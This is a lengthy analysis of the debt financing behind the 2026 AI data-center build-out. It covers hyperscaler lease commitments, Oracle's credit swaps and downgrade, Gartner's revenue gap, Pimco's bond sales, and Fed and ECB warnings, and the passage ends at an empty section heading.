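Chicago Booth gives two examples from July 2026 of how fast expectations can change. A Chinese laboratory released a free AI model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones, and US lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models. Either could reduce demand for paid computing, though neither seems to have done so yet. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew by 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft and 103 percent at Google.

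Comparing contracted revenue with commitments dollar for dollar is also misleading. Google Cloud kept 36.2 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter. If Alphabet earns the same margin on its $567.7 billion of contracts, fulfilling them will cost about $362 billion. Even if its commitments already include all of that cost, Alphabet has another $693 billion to cover from advertising and from cloud sales it has not yet made. That is more than four years of operating profit from Search, YouTube and its other consumer services at the current rate. However, Alphabet also uses much of the new equipment to run those services, so some of this spending protects its existing income.

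The contracted revenue also depends on whether the customers can pay. A few AI developers account for a lot of it, and their own commitments are very large compared with their income. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026 lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, *Fortune* reported. That is close to the $900 billion or more implied by the gap between the European Central Bank's count and the Federal Reserve's.

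Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, its commitments equal 13 years of revenue. Its quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion a year earlier, so it could still meet them if it keeps growing quickly. But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, and the company made a small operating loss.

OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle, worth an average of $60 billion a year, could make up as much as 45 percent of Oracle's contracted revenue.

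Chicago Booth points out that a supplier can report a long-term computing contract as contracted revenue while its lender treats the same contract as evidence of future cash and the customer lists it as a purchase commitment. If an AI developer can't pay, the supplier loses the revenue but must still pay for its own leases and chip orders.

Some of the customers also have financial ties to their suppliers. Alphabet's contracted revenue includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. That is only 3 percent of the total, but Google would lose on both its contract and its investment if the venture failed.

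### Oracle compared with Microsoft and Alphabet

If demand for AI disappoints and OpenAI pays Oracle only half of what it promised, Oracle would lose $30 billion of revenue a year. Microsoft and Alphabet could absorb a loss of that size. At the latest quarterly rate, it would take 16 percent of Microsoft's operating income and 18 percent of Alphabet's, even if their costs didn't fall. Each would still have more than $130 billion a year in operating income.

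Oracle has much less equity to absorb losses. Lebowitz puts its debt at about $130 billion and its debt-to-equity ratio at nearly four, which implies equity of around $33 billion. A $30 billion annual loss would use up nearly all of that in one year. The actual loss would be smaller than the lost revenue, since Oracle would save on electricity and on chips it had not yet bought, and it could look for other customers. But it would still owe about $15 billion a year in rent on leases signed by the end of 2025 and, at 5 percent, about $6 billion a year in interest on its debt.

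| | Microsoft | Alphabet | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income, latest quarter times four | $184 billion | $162 billion | – |
| Off-balance-sheet commitments | $558 billion | $1,055 billion | $273 billion |
| Contracted revenue | $677 billion | $568 billion | $664 billion |
| Debt plus commitments, compared with equity in spring 2026 | About 1 times | About 1 times | More than 10 times |

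Oracle lacks enough equity and other income to keep paying if its contracted revenue does not arrive, even though it has the smallest commitments in the table and almost as much contracted revenue as Microsoft. This is a good reason not to rank the companies by their share of the $2.6 trillion.

Microsoft still had cash left after its capital spending and returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the quarter. It could cut such payments if it needed the money. Alphabet, by contrast, has already stopped buying back shares and has begun selling them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening divide, with some of Microsoft's rivals turning more to the capital markets. Alphabet can sell shares because investors want them, but that demand may not last through an AI slump.

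### What they could cancel, delay or rent out

A company whose AI income disappoints would first cut the spending it hasn't yet committed to. Alphabet, for example, plans to spend more than $300 billion in 2027 but could still drop anything it hasn't ordered. However, commitments are growing by more than $100 billion a quarter, so the uncommitted part of the budget may be shrinking.

Canceling a signed contract is harder, and the terms vary. Chicago Booth warns lenders that a ten-year contract offers little protection if the customer can leave after 90 days. Allianz Global Investors tells its clients to choose projects whose leases in effect require the tenant to repay the project's debt if it leaves. Meta's guarantee in Louisiana gives lenders similar protection.

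Such terms help one group of lenders at the expense of another. If Meta can't leave a building cheaply, the lenders who financed the building are safer, but holders of Meta's ordinary bonds have to share its cash with them. An investor who wants strict leases in a data-center fund therefore has more reason to worry about the same tenant's corporate bonds.

Delays can temporarily help a tenant's cash flow. Microsoft cut its capital spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity. But Microsoft could lose sales while it waits, and it will presumably still pay for most of the capacity when it arrives.

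Companies could also rent out space or computing capacity they do not need, which would be easy at present. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, said in July that demand was still outpacing the company's investment and that the whole industry was short of supply, CFO Dive reported. Allianz Global Investors expects strong demand through 2027 but sees a risk of too much capacity later. A company would be most likely to want a subtenant during such a glut, when its competitors also had empty data centre space and rents were falling.

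Cutting spending may protect a company's own bondholders but hurt lenders elsewhere. Schmedders points out that if one tech giant reduced its spending plans, several investments could lose value together, even if the company kept paying everything it already owed.

### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated in October that the owners of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return on their investment. It expects no more than $3.6 trillion of business and consumer AI revenue to be tied to those data centers, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

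According to Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, Gartner forecasts worldwide spending of $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, with nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and $6 trillion in the following four years. Gartner expects AI software, services and consumer products to bring in $4.4 trillion by 2030, with no more than 30 percent going toward the infrastructure. Thirty percent of $4.4 trillion is $1.3 trillion, so the figures are consistent only if the $4.4 trillion is revenue for 2030 alone and the $3.6 trillion is the infrastructure's share over the whole period.

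The gap is not a forecast of unpaid bills, because much of the equipment will be fairly new at the end of 2030 and will keep earning money afterward. If spending rises steadily from $1.2 trillion in 2027 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, and everything lasts five years, about $3.9 trillion of the $7.5 trillion would still be usable after 2030. The other $3.6 trillion would be used up, which equals the revenue Gartner expects. That is still a bad result, because it leaves nothing for electricity, staff or interest, but it is much better than a $4.9 trillion loss.

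Gartner expects large write-downs, in which a company lowers the recorded value of assets that can't earn back their cost. It estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of spending is at risk of being written down by the end of 2030 if companies keep spending at their current pace. A write-down uses no cash, so it would not stop Microsoft from paying its bills, but even a modest one could wipe out Oracle's thin equity.

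The 12 percent return is a standard for shareholders, and Gartner does not expect the industry to reach it before the end of 2032. Lenders can do well even if the return is much lower, since a company that borrows at 5 percent only needs its whole business to earn enough to pay the interest. Gartner's revenue figure may also miss some of the benefit to Meta and Google. 王 notes that Meta earns money from AI mainly by making its advertising more effective, rather than by selling AI products or computing.

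Gartner thinks the danger is greatest for neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI computing. It predicts that more than 80 percent of them will stop operating independently by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet can draw on other income. But Microsoft also buys computing from neoclouds, so if one failed, Microsoft might have to find other capacity for customers it had already promised to serve.

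## What bond prices, swaps and ratings show

The prices of bonds and credit default swaps reflect lenders' views of whether these companies will earn enough to pay. Those prices moved a great deal in 2026, both before and after Allianz published its study.

### What lenders earn for the risk

Allianz calculates that the average swap on the eight companies costs about 50 basis points a year, up from about 22. It also finds that lenders earn under 1 percent a year on the companies' five-year bonds and around 2 percent on their ten-year bonds.

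Oracle raises the average considerably. Insuring its debt cost 198 basis points a year in mid-July, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. If Allianz took a simple average at about that time, the eight prices add up to 400 basis points, Oracle accounts for about half of that, and the other seven companies average about 29.

The five-year figure of under 1 percent fits these swap prices, but the ten-year figure is harder to explain. A lender who earns 2 percent a year for ten years collects 20 percent of the loan. If the first five years bring in 5 percent, the last five must bring in 15 percent, or 3 percent a year. If lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, that corresponds to a default chance of about 5 percent a year, or more than one in five over the last five years. Allianz considers default remote, so it can't mean to imply a chance that high.

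Oracle and SpaceX could be raising the average by themselves only if their spreads were very high. If the other six companies had spreads of 1 percent on ten-year bonds, these two would have to average 5 percent, but Oracle's swap cost about 2 percent at the time. Andrew Weinberg, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund firm Saba Capital, also said that spreads at most of the big tech companies were only slightly below the corporate average, Treasury & Risk (2026) reported in February.

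The 2 percent may include the extra yield that investors want for any ten-year loan, even one to a government. If so, they earn less than 2 percent for the risk of default, which strengthens Allianz's case that they are underpaid.

### How a bond loses value without a default

A bond's duration measures how much its price responds to a change in its yield. The price of a bond with a duration of 8 falls by about 8 percent if its yield rises by one percentage point. Duration is just under 8 for a ten-year bond with a 5 percent coupon and about 4.3 for a five-year bond with the same coupon.

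If the spread on a bond with a duration of 8 widens by 20 basis points, as in Allianz's severe stress test, the price falls by 8 × 0.20 = 1.6 percent, which takes a $1,000 bond to $984. If the spread was initially 1 percent, the holder was earning $10 a year for the credit risk, so the $16 loss equals about 19 months of that income. A five-year bond would lose only about $9.

By the same arithmetic, investment-grade bonds in general have a thin cushion, which Subran and colleagues put at about 10 basis points. A spread of 0.8 percent divided by a duration of 8 is 0.1 percentage points. If spreads widen by more than that in a year, government bonds of the same duration will have returned more, even if every company pays on time.

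Some investors lost far more than this in 2026. Bonds financing a data-center campus for Oracle in Michigan were issued at 98.7 cents on the dollar and had dropped to about 88 cents by late October, according to 杨, in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*. At a duration of 8, that 11 percent loss would take a rise in yield of about 1.4 percentage points.

### The autumn sell-off

Allianz wrote in September that "spread risk will increasingly surface". It gave no amount or date, so the forecast would be hard to disprove, but some of these bonds did very badly over the next three months.

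Oracle's credit default swap price reached 371 basis points at the end of November, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). On December 4 it hit a record 385, almost twice the July price, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. If bondholders would recover 40 cents on the dollar in a default, that price implies a default chance of about 6.4 percent a year, or 27 percent over five years, though swap prices tend to overstate the odds. Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47 percent that day, compared with about 5.2 percent for investment-grade dollar bonds in July.

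The immediate cause was a report that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent. Oracle's shares fell by about 7 percent. According to the newspaper Sing Tao Daily, investors saw little danger to Oracle's sales over the next 12 months but doubted its 2030 target of $225 billion. They also sold the bonds of AI companies generally.

Meta's swap price set a record in October, after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company would bet even more heavily on AI. SpaceX's price set a record in November, according to *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026). Oracle, Meta and SpaceX are the three companies that looked weaker in Allianz's models than in their official ratings. The swap market's concern about them gives the models some support, although Oracle's problems were already well known by September.

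Oracle's rise since July would lift the eight-company average from 50 to about 73 basis points even if the other seven prices hadn't changed. In that case, a reader could wrongly conclude from the average that lending to Microsoft had become riskier.

The sell-off had somewhat different causes from those Allianz emphasized. Allianz expected pressure on spreads as leases turned into recognized debt, which happens slowly. Its other warning, that share prices could "reverse in a quarter", describes the autumn better. Companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of stock market value between June and mid-November, as Schmedders notes, and Oracle's shares were down 47 percent for the year by the end of November. Most of Oracle's leases have yet to become debt. It had $288 billion of leases that had not started, 2.3 times its total debt of $125.3 billion.

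Market moves in the spring fit Allianz's argument more closely. Karoui found that in May the hyperscalers' bonds were doing worse than other investment-grade bonds, while investors in their shares were becoming more optimistic. Bondholders were more likely reacting to the prospect of several years of heavy borrowing than to a loss of faith in AI, which should have hurt the shares too.

### Pimco's sales

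Pimco, one of the world's largest bond managers, put about $18 billion into the debt for Meta's Louisiana campus in 2025 and $10 billion into the Oracle campus in Michigan in April 2026. By late October it had cut both holdings by about half. According to 杨, it sold some $3 billion of the Meta bonds for more than face value within six to eight months of buying them.

The fall from 98.7 to 88 cents on the dollar is a loss of about $535 million on $5 billion of the Michigan bonds. Pimco avoided roughly that loss by selling half its holding, but it has a paper loss of the same size on the half it kept. Its loss relative to what it paid is smaller, because it bought at a discount to the issue price as one of the deal's main investors.

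Pimco stayed out of several other AI deals, including about $11 billion of junk bonds from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. But it took $4 billion of a large SpaceX financing and remains one of the biggest holders of both the Meta and Oracle bonds. Its sales therefore look more like taking profits and reducing two very large positions than leaving AI debt.

Bonds backed by data centers leased to hyperscalers yielded 146 basis points more than the tenants' own bonds on November 10, down from nearly 180 in late September, according to 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026). In November, Pimco strategist Karoui predicted that the gap would shrink further because permit restrictions and rising costs were delaying construction, which means fewer new bonds.

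Pimco would profit if that happened, since it still owns many of them. The measure can also improve while bondholders lose money. If the spread on Oracle's own bonds widens by 100 basis points and the spread on bonds for its data centers by 66, the gap narrows by 34, but both kinds of bond have fallen in price.

### How rating agencies treat leases and guarantees

Moody's adds a lease to its adjusted measure of debt when the lease starts, according to its February report. Until then, the lease appears in neither that measure nor the balance sheet. Deals like Meta's in Louisiana may become an exception.

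S&P, which adds nothing for Meta's guarantee there, has said that it could change this "over time regardless of accounting treatment", IFR reports.

But a rating also depends on forecasts, so an agency can consider a lease before adding it to debt. S&P expects Meta's debt to rise from a tenth of a year's earnings in 2025 to more than a year's earnings in 2027, according to Prokerala's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). This ratio is also called leverage, but it isn't directly comparable with Allianz's leverage, which measures debt against the market value of assets.

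Counting each of Meta's future leases today, instead of when it starts, would add roughly 1.6 to the company's ratio of debt to earnings, which S&P expects to be just above 1 in 2027. This estimate discounts the $279 billion of leases by 24 percent, like Microsoft's finance leases, to $212 billion. In place of earnings, it uses Meta's operating cash flow, which is about $131 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate. Some of the leases will start by 2027, so S&P's forecast presumably includes them already.

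### Rating actions in 2026

| Month | Agency | Borrower | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Moody's | Meta | Kept the rating at Aa3 with a stable outlook |
| July | S&P | Oracle | Cut the rating from BBB to BBB-, with a stable outlook |
| July | Fitch | Meta's El Paso vehicle | Expected to rate its bonds AA- |
| October | S&P | Meta | Kept the rating at AA- but changed the outlook from stable to negative |
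| November | Moody's | Oracle | Kept the rating at Baa2 with a negative outlook |

Meta's strong results and leading position in advertising reassured Moody's in February, according to Insider Monkey's *Meta Platforms Inc. (META)*. S&P was also fairly optimistic earlier in the year, expecting Meta's cash flow to strengthen as AI raised revenue, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026). But by October it thought Meta's ability to make money from AI was "more limited than that of its peers". It forecast that Meta's capital spending would rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027.

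The negative outlook means S&P could cut the rating within two years. A cut of one notch would leave Meta at A+, still far above junk. S&P gave the same outlook to the vehicles that borrowed for the Louisiana and El Paso campuses, so a lender who had bought debt from both to spread the risk could see both downgraded.

S&P cut Oracle's credit rating because it had raised its forecast of Oracle's 2027 capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion and saw OpenAI as a "key credit risk", according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. If OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would have data centers it couldn't fill, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own services.

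S&P gave Oracle a stable outlook because it expects the company to become more profitable as its new data centers open. According to PPC Land, the agency also considers Oracle firmly committed to an investment-grade rating and cites the company's sale of $5 billion of preferred stock as evidence. In September, Koharki (2026) argued in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that S&P was too generous. Investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk in July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. Oracle's swap price has almost doubled since then.

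Moody's still rates Oracle Baa2, one notch above S&P's rating, and in November it gave the same rating to $10 billion of planned new bonds, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026).

These changes are small compared with the shifts in Allianz's models. With the commitments included, the models put Microsoft at least four notches below its official rating and Meta at least seven, though much of Meta's gap existed before Allianz added them. The agencies also judge that Meta and Oracle are getting riskier, but they have not treated Microsoft's leases as a reason to lower its top rating.

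Swap prices lie between the two. According to Oxford Law Blogs, those for hyperscalers are well above what the official ratings would suggest, because of risks that rating methods are not designed to capture. For example, accounting rules recognize only part of the companies' commitments, and some of their bonds last much longer than today's AI equipment will stay competitive. That may be right, but unlike a rating, which is an opinion about credit risk, a swap price also depends on who wants to buy protection and how many investors are willing to sell it.

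### Other reasons for wider spreads

Investors may demand higher yields simply because the companies have sold so many bonds. IESE Insight estimates that AI-related debt makes up about 15 percent of the US investment-grade market. Oracle alone has about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's main US investment-grade index, more than any other nonfinancial company. A fund that limits how much it holds in one company has to stop buying when it reaches that limit, however safe it considers the bonds. In July, MUFG attributed wider spreads partly to record bond sales, their unexpected timing and the prospect of several more years of similar sales.

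More borrowing is coming. The six largest hyperscalers will spend more than $1.3 trillion by 2027, according to S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), though Pimco expects companies to cut or postpone some of their plans. The heavy supply of bonds is a good explanation for their weak prices in May, when shares were doing well, but it doesn't explain why investors worry so much more about Oracle than about Alphabet, whose long-term debt has grown almost sixfold in a year.

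Interest rates matter for bond prices but much less for swaps. On September 1, Allianz Trade published questions about a "bond market rout" that had dominated the financial news since the summer. If government yields rise by half a percentage point, a bond with a duration of 8 loses about 4 percent of its value even if its credit spread stays the same. Rising yields may have caused part of the loss on the Michigan bonds. Swap prices don't include a risk-free rate, so higher government yields can't directly explain the rise in the price of Oracle's swaps.

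Banks that hedge their loans can push up swap prices. Weinberg described many buyers as "captive flow", such as bank lending desks, which need protection whether or not it is cheap. Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion to the owner of a data center that Oracle rents. Insuring half of the loan with swaps on Oracle at 385 basis points would cost about $19 million a year. The bank may accept that price because the hedge lets it keep lending. In February, hedge funds, including Weinberg's, were willing to sell such swaps because most big tech companies had little debt.

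Investors also use swaps on one company to hedge against trouble in the whole AI industry. S&P Global (2026) describes investors doing this with swaps on an unnamed cloud company, which seems to be Oracle, that has data-center leases of up to two decades. An investor who owns shares in a private AI developer may find no swap on that developer and buy one on Oracle instead. The price of swaps on Oracle would then rise on bad news about other companies, and it would rise more if few other investors were trading them.

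Thin trading and hedging could exaggerate Oracle's swap price of 385 basis points, but they can't account for most of it, because Oracle's ordinary bonds also became much cheaper. An exaggerated price can still do harm. Syz Group (2026) warns that higher swap prices may raise the companies' borrowing costs, which would make it harder for their AI investments to pay off. One extra percentage point of interest on the $10 billion of bonds that Oracle planned in November would cost it $100 million a year. Syz Group compares the danger to that of the ABX, an index that let investors bet against subprime mortgages in 2005 and 2006. The index's fall led to bank losses, forced sales and still wider spreads.

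## Who would bear the losses

Funds and insurers that owned Oracle's bonds lost money when the bonds fell in price this autumn. Landlords, chip-leasing vehicles and small cloud companies have also borrowed heavily for the AI build-out, often from different lenders.

### Who holds the debt

Stefan Hepp, who wrote the Chicago Booth article on AI debt, divides the financing into five types.

| Type of debt | Amount | Typical lenders |
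|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | About $520 billion | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds |
| Loans for particular data centers | About $250 billion | Banks, private credit funds, insurers |
| Private credit | About $200 billion | Funds that invest for pension plans, endowments and insurers |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | About $60 billion | Insurers, pension funds |
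| Loans to specialist computing companies, secured on chips and other assets | About $35 billion | Private credit funds and other specialist lenders |

The total is about $1.07 trillion, nearly half of it in the hyperscalers' own bonds. The private credit figure is Hepp's own estimate, because that market is hard to observe. Lichtenberg reports a higher total from the Federal Reserve, which put public debt tied to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion in October, excluding private credit. Hepp's article covers events only up to the summer, so heavy borrowing since then may explain part of the difference.

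The order of repayment determines who loses first. Suppose a campus cost $10 billion. The owners put in $2 billion, a private credit fund made a junior loan of $2 billion, and banks made senior loans of $6 billion. If the campus later sells for $7 billion, the banks get all their money back, the fund gets $1 billion and the owners get nothing.

The fund may have borrowed too. If it raised $800 million of its $2 billion from another bank, it can still repay that bank, but its investors keep only $200 million of the $1.2 billion they put in. The fund's lender starts to lose money if the campus sells for less than $6.8 billion, while the banks that lent directly to the campus lose money only if it sells for less than $6 billion. Lending to a fund can therefore be riskier for a bank than lending to the project.

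According to the Fed, holders of the riskier debt include high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies, which lend to smaller businesses and often sell shares to the public. Some are already under strain. Investors have been withdrawing more from business development companies than they put in, and the funds continue to limit withdrawals, according to 樊. Borrowing by the largest life insurers is also high by historical standards.

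### Hepp's estimate of the losses

Hepp modeled a severe reassessment of AI debt in which AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion. Lenders lose much less, about $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6 to 13 percent of the debt in the table. A data center with a financially sound tenant can keep repaying its loans even if technology shares collapse.

Private credit funds and specialized AI infrastructure funds would take the first permanent losses. The money lost would come mainly from the pension plans and endowments that invest in them, and from insurers owned by private equity firms. Banks and traditional insurers usually have senior claims, so Hepp expects them to lose less, although the market value of their holdings could still fall a lot.

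The estimate is an illustration, not a forecast, and it depends on the size of the market. Adding Hepp's figure of $200 billion for private credit to the Fed's figure of $1.1 trillion gives $1.3 trillion of debt. The same percentage losses on that amount would be $73 billion to $171 billion.

### What the Fed's $1 trillion covers

The largest US bank holding companies have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to AI financing and related businesses, according to the Fed's November report. The exposure is to large technology firms, data-center developers, special-purpose vehicles and private credit vehicles related to advanced computing, and utility companies, according to the list quoted in International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026).

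Exposure is the amount a bank has at stake, which is usually far more than it expects to lose. A loan to Microsoft counts the same as a loan to a developer with one unfinished building. The utilities also sell electricity to homes and factories, though EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) describes them as companies involved in advanced-computing finance. Adding the $1 trillion to Hepp's total would count many bank loans twice.

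The Fed also found that banks had committed more than $2.8 trillion of credit to other financial institutions by the second quarter of 2026. Only part of this lending supports AI, and it is hard to tell which part. At the Fed's October meeting, several policymakers worried that supervisors' data "may not fully capture banks' indirect exposure" through such institutions, including credit lines to private credit funds. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that bank lending to private credit had grown for a decade, but the Boston Fed had only limited information about the market.

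The Fed considers the banking system sound and tests every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. The test is less informative about loans whose final use supervisors can't trace.

### How a vehicle's problems reach a bank

The officials at the Bank for International Settlements use "shadow borrowing" to mean obligations that are economically similar to debt but mostly stay off a company's balance sheet. The term fits Meta's Louisiana deal, in which a financing vehicle borrows and Meta's rent repays the debt. It fits an ordinary chip order less well, since nobody has lent Meta money to buy the chips.

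Banks provide credit lines to such vehicles. The officials quoted in Insurance Journal say problems could come from "refinancing pressures at the vehicle level", changes in private lenders' willingness to lend, and guarantees that come due.

A vehicle may be unable to afford refinancing even if its tenant never misses a payment. Suppose it has a $5 billion loan at 6 percent, so it pays $300 million of interest a year out of $400 million of rent. After four years it has to replace the loan, and lenders now want 9 percent. The interest would rise to $450 million, $50 million more than the rent. The bank must then extend the old loan on easier terms, find someone to put in more money, or take over the building. Vantage's four-year loans for Oracle's sites carry this risk. The bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus carry much less of it, because the rent is meant to repay them gradually by 2049.

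Private credit funds tend to lend freely in good times and pull back in bad ones. A bank may finance construction expecting a fund to take over the loan once the building opens. If investors have stopped putting money into the fund by then, the bank is left with a loan it had planned to hold for only two or three years.

A guarantee protects a vehicle's lenders, but the guarantor needs cash to pay it. A tech company might draw that cash from its bank credit lines, which would mean its banks were lending it more in the middle of a slump. The largest guarantee, Nvidia's promise of up to $105 billion in Ohio, takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Nvidia had to pay, the loss would move from the campus's lenders to Nvidia's shareholders and, if the payment was large enough, its bondholders. This is why the Fed warns that big tech companies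 may absorb losses from weaker companies and are more exposed than their balance sheets suggest.

### The European Central Bank's comparison with 2008

*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), a short study in the November review of the European Central Bank (ECB), compares AI debt with earlier bubbles. In its downside case, AI earnings disappoint and the full debt for the build-out "would gradually be recognised on balance sheets". The companies' leverage would rise and their credit ratings would worsen.

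However, the leases will become recognized debt even if earnings are excellent. Disappointing earnings would change how easily the companies could carry that debt.

Lichtenberg lists five similarities to the years before 2008 that the authors describe:

- Some obligations work like debt, but companies do not record them as debt.
- Chipmakers finance their own customers, which inflates expected revenue.
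- Bond investors may not believe the credit ratings.
- Some loans last longer than the equipment they pay for.
- Borrowing is growing outside the banks.

Bond investors seem to doubt the hyperscalers' credit ratings. Colliander (2026) reports in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* that spreads on their bonds have widened compared with those of other companies with the same rating, especially on long-term bonds. The mismatch between loans and equipment is serious for debt secured on chips, but less serious for the Louisiana and El Paso bonds, which seem to pay mainly for buildings.

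*Fortune*'s example of off-balance-sheet trouble is Citigroup, which said in December 2007 that it would take $49 billion of assets from its investment vehicles onto its own books to prevent downgrades and forced sales. Those vehicles relied on short-term borrowing that lenders could refuse to renew within months. A tech company's lease has a known start date and its landlord's debt often lasts for years, so the same process would be much slower. Hepp similarly argues that many AI lenders do not depend on short-term funding, so they could recognize losses gradually through restructurings, delayed projects and lower valuations.

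The comparison with 2008 is also weaker for the banks. In the foreword to its review, the ECB says euro-area banks are not materially exposed to a fall in AI assets and have ample capital and cash. The share of their loans in trouble was 2.2 percent in September, a record low. The banks could still suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-banks, which increasingly provide their funding. Rules to contain risks across the financial system are less developed for these firms than for banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

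The ECB warns that credit-fueled investment could well lead to overcapacity and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy, as 潇湘 (2026) reports in *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀*. The bank does not call AI a bubble. Hepp cites as a precedent the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, which became essential even though many of their first owners could not survive their debts.

So far, European investors have bought the new bonds without difficulty. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament on November 6 that heavy issuance had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs but had only small, temporary effects on similar companies. The hyperscalers now account for almost 8 percent of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years to maturity, so a European fund that follows the market already lends to them.

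### Forced sales by hedge funds

In a speech in Milan on November 16, Fed governor Michael Barr was less worried about direct losses on AI debt than about hedge funds that have borrowed heavily and might have to sell assets quickly. He argued that the debt behind the boom was still limited and that the largest banks had plenty of capital, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

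Suppose a hedge fund has $10 billion of its investors' money, borrows $30 billion and buys $40 billion of AI shares and bonds. Its assets are four times its capital, the most its lenders allow. If prices fall by 10 percent, the assets are worth $36 billion and the fund's capital drops to $6 billion. It can now hold only $24 billion of assets, so it must sell $12 billion. These sales are three times as large as the fund's loss, and they push prices down further for everyone else.

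The hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed in July when its leveraged AI investments went wrong. Its assets under management fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion, Colliander reports. Hedge-fund leverage is at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013 and is concentrated in a few funds.

Barr also described a dependence that bank capital can't fix. Large cloud companies and chipmakers have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and young cloud companies, which use the money to buy computing power and chips from those investors. The sum is small for the investors but essential for the recipients, which eventually need enough paying customers to replace it. Lenders to a young cloud company could lose money if its suppliers stopped investing before then.

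### How one customer's cuts can hurt several investments

Hepp warns that an institution can own several kinds of investment that all depend on the same customer. For example, a pension fund might put $100 million into each of four investments that depend on one hyperscaler. The hyperscaler might then announce that it will order fewer chips and probably won't renew its data-center leases in full, while still paying everything it owes. Nobody would have defaulted.

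One of the four investments is a stake in a data center that earns $100 million of rent a year. The lease has five years left, and the owners had expected to collect the same rent for ten years after that. At an 8 percent discount rate, those 15 years of rent are worth $856 million. If the owners now expect only $70 million a year after the lease ends, the value falls 16 percent, to $719 million. But the data center has $600 million of debt, so the owners' share falls 54 percent, from $256 million to $119 million.

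The table uses that result and makes simple assumptions about the other three investments.

| Investment of $100 million | What changes | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a chipmaker | Investors expect 20 percent less profit | −$20 million |
| Stake in the data center | Investors expect less rent after the lease | −$54 million |
| Five-year bonds of a small cloud company | Credit spread widens by 2 percentage points | −$9 million |
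| Ten-year bonds of the hyperscaler itself | Credit spread narrows by 0.2 points because it will borrow less | +$2 million |

The pension fund loses about $81 million, a fifth of its $400 million, even though its holdings seemed spread across shares, property and two kinds of bonds. Only the bonds of the company that cut spending gain value. Allianz's study is about the bonds of large tech companies, so a spending cut could make the eight companies it covers look safer while investors elsewhere lost money.

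The lower valuation has also raised the data center's debt from 70 to 83 percent of the building's value. If the loan agreement sets a limit of 80 percent, the owners must repay about $25 million early or renegotiate, even though the tenant has not missed a rent payment.

### Allianz's own interests

Allianz is a large bond investor and owns Pimco, which put about $28 billion into debt for Meta's Louisiana campus and Oracle's Michigan campus before selling about half. Pimco invests mostly for outside clients, so those clients bear most of the gains and losses on such bonds, while Allianz earns fees.

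Some of these interests conflict. An investor that plans to buy new bonds benefits if borrowers have to offer higher yields, and a report that calls current yields too low might help raise them slightly. But wider spreads hurt an investor that already owns the bonds. If Pimco still holds about $14 billion of the two campuses' debt and the debt's duration is 8, spreads that widen by 20 basis points would cost the holders about $224 million. A buyer of $10 billion of new bonds would earn only $20 million more a year from the same increase.

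Warnings about credit risk also advertise Allianz Trade's insurance, while Allianz Global Investors, which recommends data-center debt, has an interest in a calmer message.

Pimco began selling the Meta bonds months before the study came out, so its sales are not evidence that Allianz used the study to prepare investors for them. The group also does not seem to have a single view of the market. In September, the study predicted more pressure on the tech companies' spreads, but in November a Pimco strategist expected the extra yield on data-center bonds to shrink.

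Allianz's interests matter little for the growth in commitments, because readers can check it against company filings and the counts by Moody's and the Fed. They matter more for the parts that outsiders can't reproduce, such as the scale used to convert Meta's low leverage into a Baa rating. Readers could largely check those parts too if Allianz published a full table of inputs and results for each company.

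### Dutch pensions and Austrian companies

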